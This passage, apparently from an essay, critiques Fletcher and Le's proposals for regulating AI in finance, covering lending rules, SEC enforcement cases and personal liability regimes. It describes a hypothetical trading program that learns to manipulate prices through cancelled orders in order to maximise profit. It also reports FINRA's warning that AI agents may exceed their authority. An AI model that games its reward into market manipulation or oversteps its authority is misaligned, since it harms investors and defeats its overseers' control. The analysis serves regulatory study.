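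The rule also bars for-profit lenders from using race, color, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for special purpose credit programs, which serve people who would otherwise struggle to get credit. Upstart had proposed such a program during the monitorship to reduce disparities.

The CFPB bases the change on the wording of the Act. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, replies in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) that regulators and courts had consistently read the Act the other way for 50 years. The National Fair Housing Alliance has asked a federal court in Washington to set the rule aside, arguing, among other things, that the CFPB allowed only 32 days for comments and did not answer them adequately. Relman Colfax, Upstart's former monitor, is one of the firms representing the Alliance. The case was pending in mid-2026,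 and the Alliance had not asked the court to suspend the rule while the case proceeded.

Other laws still apply to some lending outcomes. The Fair Housing Act covers mortgages and other loans secured on homes, and the Supreme Court accepted disparate impact claims under it in 2015. State laws can also cover personal and car loans. The National Law Review reports that the Massachusetts attorney general settled with a student lender that had allegedly failed to test its AI models for disparate impact and had used default rates at particular colleges as an input. So a lender may still need to test outcomes in some states even when federal credit rules no longer give it a reason to.

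### Deleted data and false data

Fair lending tests do little to help people whose data a company used without proper permission. Fletcher and Le point to a remedy in the Federal Trade Commission's settlement with Everalbum, a photo app developer. The agency had accused Everalbum of misleading users about their control over the use of their photos to train facial recognition. The settlement required the company to delete the improperly used data and the models and algorithms developed from it.

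Deleting the model matters because training carries information from the photographs into the model's numbers. A company that deleted only the photographs would keep much of what it had gained from them. A regulator can order the deletion without understanding how the model works, but it must know which data went into which model. A lender might lose an entire credit model over one improper source, which gives firms a strong reason to check their sources before training. The penalty does not address data that was properly obtained but is biased or out of date.

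Outsiders can also feed false or misleading data to a sound model. Magnuson describes researchers who put a few stickers on a stop sign and made a program misread it every time. In finance, a criminal who learns which patterns set off a fraud alert can avoid them, and a borrower who knows which facts improve a credit model's rating can change them without becoming more likely to repay. Checking the training data does not prevent this, because the misleading inputs arrive after training. It helps more against someone who plants false records in the training data.

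Fletcher and Le confuse this manipulation with generative adversarial networks. They introduce the term "generative adversarial artificial intelligence" but describe it in words that Magnuson used for manipulating inputs. A generative adversarial network is a pair of neural networks that developers train against each other. One produces imitations, such as artificial photographs, and the other tries to tell them from real examples, until the imitations become hard to detect. A fraudster might use such a network to forge a document, but wouldn't need one to keep a payment just below the amount that triggers an alert.

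Fletcher and Le also treat deep learning as separate from machine learning. They say machine learning cannot model relationships between features of the data, but even methods simpler than deep learning can do this. For example, they can capture that a recent move and a new job count for more together than separately. Deep learning is a branch of machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers, so a rule written for machine learning would already cover it. This weakens Fletcher and Le's argument that newer techniques like deep learning will make such rules outdated.

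## Making people and firms answer for an algorithm

A regulator that understands a model and has checked its data still needs someone to hold responsible when the model does harm. Fletcher and Le think securities law makes this difficult because it often requires scienter, a guilty state of mind that usually means intent or recklessness. Legally, a program has no state of mind, and its programmers may have intended nothing wrong if they designed it to make money and it arrived at an illegal method on its own.

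The difficulty of establishing intent disappears when people use an algorithm to carry out their own plan. In 2015 the Department of Justice charged an e-commerce executive with developing pricing software and agreeing with others to use it to coordinate poster prices. The intent lay in the alleged agreement, and the software was only a means of carrying it out.

Fletcher (2021) had already argued, in *Deterring Algorithmic Manipulation*, that market manipulation law should drop its scienter (intent) requirement and focus on the harm an algorithm does to the market. Punishment deters people only if it is reasonably certain, and the intent of the human behind an algorithm can be nearly impossible to establish except in the most blatant cases. The requirement therefore encourages wrongdoers to hide behind algorithms.

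### Where negligence is enough

Some securities laws already don't require scienter. In *Aaron v. SEC* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the SEC must prove scienter under some antifraud provisions but not others. The Investment Advisers Act is similarly divided. Under several provisions, the SEC needs to prove only negligence, a failure to take reasonable care.

| Provision | What it prohibits | What the SEC must prove |
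|---|---|---|
| Securities Exchange Act, section 10(b), and Rule 10b-5 | Fraud and manipulation in securities trading | Scienter |
| Securities Act, section 17(a)(1) | Schemes to defraud in selling securities | Scienter |
| Securities Act, section 17(a)(2) | False or misleading statements in selling securities | Negligence |
| Securities Act, section 17(a)(3) | Business practices that work as a fraud in selling securities | Negligence |
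| Investment Advisers Act, section 206(1) | An adviser's schemes to defraud clients | Scienter |
| Investment Advisers Act, section 206(2) | An adviser's practices that work as a fraud on clients | Negligence |
| Investment Advisers Act, section 206(4) | Deceptive practices by advisers, and breaches of related SEC rules, such as the duty to have compliance procedures | No scienter needed |

Fletcher and Le therefore overgeneralize when they write that the securities regime "requires a level of intentionality in wrongdoing". Their claim fits market manipulation best. Section 206 protects an adviser's clients, so it doesn't cover a firm that trades with its own money and harms others in the market. Section 17(a)(3) might reach such a firm, but only if the SEC could show that its trading worked as a fraud on buyers.

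### What the SEC has punished

Fletcher and Le use two SEC cases to show how enforcement applies to faulty algorithms. In one, the money manager AXA Rosenberg used a model that chose shares largely without human involvement. The model had a component that estimated risks and an optimizer that balanced them against expected returns. In April 2007, two programmers linked a new version of the risk component to the optimizer. Some risk figures arrived as decimals and others as percentages, and the code failed to convert them, so a 5 percent risk that arrived as 0.05 would have been read as 0.05 percent. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of AXA Rosenberg Group LLC* (2011), the error affected 608 of 1,421 client portfolios and caused losses of about $217 million.

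An employee found the error in June 2009 and wanted to fix it immediately. Barr Rosenberg, the firm's co-founder, told the people who knew about it to keep quiet and not to fix it yet. The firm corrected the code between September and November, but meanwhile it blamed market volatility when clients complained about their returns. It disclosed the error to the SEC in March 2010, after learning that examiners were coming, and to its clients in April.

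The SEC charged the AXA companies under sections 17(a)(2), 17(a)(3), 206(2) and 206(4), none of which requires scienter. It called the violations "willful", which here means only that a firm knew what it was doing, not that it knew it was breaking the law. The companies repaid their clients in full and paid a $25 million penalty. Rosenberg also faced a charge under section 206(1), which does require scienter. The SEC (2011) announced that he had agreed to pay $2.5 million and accept a lifetime ban from the securities industry.

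The SEC (2012) described these as the first enforcement actions to arise from errors in a quantitative investment model, but the charges were mostly about what the firm said and hid. The SEC also faulted the firm's compliance procedures and noted that nobody had independently checked the programmers' work. If the firm had disclosed and fixed the error in June 2009, the SEC would have had a much weaker case, even though the faulty code had been running for two years.

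The case of Wealthfront, a robo-adviser (a firm that manages portfolios by software), had even less to do with a model error. Wealthfront sold investments at a loss to lower its clients' taxes. A client who buys the same investment within 30 days of such a sale makes a "wash sale" and cannot use the loss to lower that year's taxes. Wealthfront told clients that it monitored all their accounts to avoid wash sales. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Wealthfront Advisers, LLC* (2018), this was false, and at least 31 percent of the enrolled accounts had some wash sales between October 2012 and May 2016.

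Fletcher and Le present this as an unintentional malfunction of an algorithm that failed to flag the trades. The SEC found that Wealthfront had never programmed its software to monitor every account for such trades. The software worked as built, but the firm described it wrongly, and an accurate description would have avoided the charge about monitoring. The 31 percent figure also makes the damage sound larger than it was, since wash sales made up only about 2.3 percent of the tax losses Wealthfront harvested from 2014 to 2016. The firm paid $250,000 to settle this and several unrelated charges, including paying bloggers for client referrals without the required disclosures.

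A later case comes closer to punishing a firm for the state of its models. In January 2025, the SEC (2025) announced that the investment adviser Two Sigma had breached its duty to clients by failing to reasonably address vulnerabilities in its models that employees had recognized by March 2019. Two Sigma repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts and agreed to $90 million in penalties, which also covered a breach of whistleblower rules. In September, the SEC sued Jian Wu, a former Two Sigma modeler. According to FX News Group's *SEC charges quantitative model developer with defrauding Two Sigma* (2025), the agency alleges that Wu secretly manipulated at least fourteen models between November 2021 and August 2023 to earn more pay.

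The Two Sigma case shows that a firm can be held accountable for neglecting a model, as well as for lying about one. But Two Sigma knew about the weakness, and the SEC blames a person for exploiting it. If a model learned harmful conduct that nobody had noticed, the firm would not have known about the problem, and no person would have exploited it.

The SEC may also bring few such cases for now. In March 2026, it settled with another robo-adviser, Ally Invest Advisors, which had kept 30 percent of clients' money in its default accounts as cash without adequately disclosing that this benefited its affiliates. The law firm Stradley Ronon's alert *SEC Settles Charges with Robo-Adviser for Disclosure-Based Breach of Fiduciary Duty* notes that all but one of the fiduciary cases brought under the SEC's current chairman, Paul Atkins, rest on a failure to disclose conflicts of interest. They do not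 rely on the broader duty of care, which would be more useful against an adviser that disclosed everything but tested its model badly.

Fletcher and Le see advantages in enforcement, since an agency can respond to a problem that nobody foresaw and learn from a few cases before it writes a general rule. But they call relying on enforcement alone "unsustainable" because it burdens small firms and affects cautious innovators. The AXA case adds a practical reason. The SEC acted nearly four years after the programmers made their mistake, and it learned of the mistake only because its routine power to examine the firm prompted a confession.

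### A named person for each trading algorithm

Fletcher and Le want a "human in the loop" so that responsibility is clearer in advance. They mainly mean that a particular person has a defined role and must answer for the system, although the phrase often means that a person approves a machine's decisions. They borrow the idea of a model "owner" from bank guidance that regulators have since replaced. The owner is ultimately accountable for ensuring that a model is properly developed and used, while other people check and approve it.

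FINRA, the private body that regulates brokers, already has a weaker version. Under its Rule 1220(b)(4)(A), people at member firms who are primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying an algorithmic trading strategy must register as Securities Traders and pass the Series 57 exam, as individual traders do. The same applies to those who supervise or direct such work from day to day. FINRA wants each firm to identify people who understand both the strategy and the technology well enough to judge whether the algorithm complies with the rules.

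The rule applies to strategies for shares, preferred stock and convertible debt (bonds that the holder can exchange for shares). It leaves out algorithms that trade ordinary bonds or futures, and all credit models. It also applies only to people associated with FINRA's members, so a developer at an investment adviser that isn't a member doesn't have to register.

Fletcher and Le's boldest proposal is that FINRA should make the registered person bear "ultimate responsibility" for the algorithm's failings, "without the need for deliberate misconduct". They expect this to make traders "triple-check their work". But they leave the standard unclear. They could mean liability for negligence, which isn't deliberate, but "ultimate responsibility" suggests liability even for someone who took every reasonable precaution. They also don't say whether the penalty would be a fine, a ban or compensation,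 or who would bear it when a firm has registered both a designer and a supervisor.

### A program that learns to manipulate

The choice of standard matters most when a program learns misconduct by itself. Suppose a broker trains a program to maximize profit from trading shares for the firm's own account. The program holds 10,000 shares and places large orders to buy more. Other traders take these orders for real demand and raise the price by 2 cents. The program then sells its shares for an extra $200 and cancels its orders. It does this 500 times a day and gains $100,000. A person who did this on purpose would be manipulating the market, but nobody at the firm told the program to do it.

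| What the developer did | Rule based on intent or recklessness | Negligence rule | No-fault rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed the pattern and left the program running | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| Never tested for manipulation | Probably not liable, unless the omission was reckless | Liable | Liable |
| Tested carefully, but the tests missed it | Not liable | Not liable | Liable |

Replacing the intent standard with negligence would cover developers who didn't check for the pattern. A no-fault rule would additionally punish only careful developers, so its supporters need to show that this does some good. It could help in two ways. Regulators would not have to prove which tests would have revealed the pattern, which is hard with an opaque model. Developers would also have a reason to limit what the program can do, for instance by capping the number of orders it may cancel, because they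 would know that testing could not protect them from liability.

Removing the intent requirement also creates a difficulty, because the law now uses intent to separate manipulation from ordinary trading. Honest traders cancel orders too, and any large purchase can raise a price. A rule based only on price movements would catch a pension fund buying shares for its members. The regulator would need another test, such as whether the program's profit depended on orders it almost always cancelled. That seems workable for this example, but a program could learn other methods the test's designers had not considered.

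### Whether one person should carry the blame

The strict version of Fletcher and Le's proposal would often punish someone for things outside their control. AXA Rosenberg had not independently checked its programmers' work, and Barr Rosenberg hid the programmers' mistake. A rule that held the code's designer ultimately responsible would have put most of the blame on the wrong person. It would also tempt firms to register a junior employee whom they could blame after an accident.

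Such a rule could encourage concealment. Someone who expected even an innocent error to end their career would have less reason to speak up than the AXA employee who found the faulty code. Regulators could reduce this danger by being more lenient with people who report problems. The SEC took no action against a senior AXA executive who had argued for telling the chief executive about the error and later cooperated with investigators.

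Developers might also refuse the role or demand more pay for it. Some could move to futures trading or to firms that FINRA doesn't regulate, a kind of regulatory arbitrage that worries Fletcher and Le. Naming a responsible person doesn't give them time to intervene. Nobody can review each order from a program that sends thousands in a second, and people who watch a system that is nearly always right tend to stop checking it. The responsible person can realistically control the program's goal, tests and limits, and decide when to switch it off.

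Buckley, Zetzsche and colleagues (2021), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, offer the best reply to these objections. They argue that personal responsibility stops people from using the black box as a defense, since a manager who cannot explain a model has still chosen to use it. They think outside supervisors are unlikely to control AI effectively, so the law should give people inside the firm a reason to do it. They propose that firms investigate an AI system before using it, make sure they can explain it, and set up committees to review it.

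Fletcher and Le would connect these duties to existing personal responsibility regimes in Australia, the European Union and the United Kingdom. The British regime focuses on senior managers, and a regulator generally has to show that the manager failed to take reasonable steps. This is much easier to defend than no-fault liability for a developer, because senior managers can pay for more tests or withdraw a model, and they are harder to use as scapegoats. However, a firm may escape responsibility by documenting a committee's approval of a model that nobody really understood.

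Holding the firm liable is another way to avoid scapegoating. Hedge Fund Law Report's *SEC Fines Adviser $100 Million for Failing to Detect Alleged Cherry Picking* (2026) describes a settlement with an adviser whose former co-chief investment officer had allegedly given profitable trades to favored accounts. The SEC faulted the firm mainly for failing to police the trading and enforce its own policies. The case involved no algorithm, but a regulator could use the same reasoning against a firm that let a program trade without watching it.

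### Licensing and self-regulation

Fletcher and Le also consider requiring firms to get a license before they use an AI system, much as drug companies need approval from the Food and Drug Administration. The applicant would describe what the system does, how it protects clients, how much capital the firm has set aside for its risks and what will happen if it fails. They call this a "promising possibility" because the licensing agency could establish which kinds of AI are acceptable and steer developers toward them.

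Fletcher and Le acknowledge that licensing would be expensive and could stifle innovation, partly because a firm would probably need new approval to change an approved system. This is a serious drawback in finance because a lender or trader may need to retrain a model whenever the economy changes, whereas a drug's formula stays the same after approval. Upstart gave up its no-action letter over a similar delay in changing its model. An agency could approve a range of changes in advance, but it would then know less about the model in use.

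These costs make self-regulation attractive, and Fletcher and Le present the case for it fairly. An industry body can more easily attract experts, adapt its rules to new technology and make the industry pay for supervision. Voluntary codes can also give auditors a standard to check against. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, has proposed principles for algorithms that largely match what Fletcher and Le want. The principles include explaining decisions, describing where training data came from, keeping records for audits and holding people responsible for the algorithms they use.

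Fletcher and Le object to letting the industry enforce its own codes. Self-regulation requires insiders to put the public's interest above their own, and a code may reflect only the preferences of the firms that wrote it. As an example of this conflict of interest, they cite a 2016 letter in which Senators Elizabeth Warren and Tom Cotton accused FINRA of failing to curb repeated misconduct by its members. With so much at stake, they say, government should keep the main role in regulating AI in finance. If agencies lack expertise, lawmakers should improve the agencies' technical capacity instead of handing the job to industry.

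The argument is stronger against voluntary codes than against FINRA, which can expel members and answers to the SEC. Fletcher and Le don't reject self-regulation altogether, and their boldest proposal relies on FINRA to impose the new responsibility on traders. But if conflicts of interest make FINRA too lenient with its members, it is unlikely to adopt a rule that many of them would strongly oppose. The SEC or Congress would probably have to insist on it.

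FINRA's treatment of newer AI has so far been much milder. FINRA says in *GenAI*, part of its 2026 oversight report, that its existing rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. Rule 3110, for example, requires a broker to have a reasonably designed system of supervision. FINRA found that brokers mostly used generative AI to summarize documents and extract information from them. It suggests that they test these tools, record the prompts, answers and version used, and have people check the results.

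FINRA also warns that AI agents may act without human approval, exceed their authority or take so many steps that nobody can trace a decision. A badly designed reward could lead an agent to harm investors or markets, as in the example of the program that learned to manipulate prices. FINRA says brokers "may wish to consider" where to put human oversight, how to track an agent's actions and how to restrict them. These are suggestions, and FINRA does not ask firms to name one person to answer for each agent.

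Rule 1220 would still apply to some of the people involved with an agent that trades shares. But if a broker bought the agent from a technology company, the people who designed its rewards would usually not be associated with the broker and so would not have to register. Under Fletcher and Le's proposal, the broker's own supervisor could then bear ultimate responsibility for a design that someone else chose.
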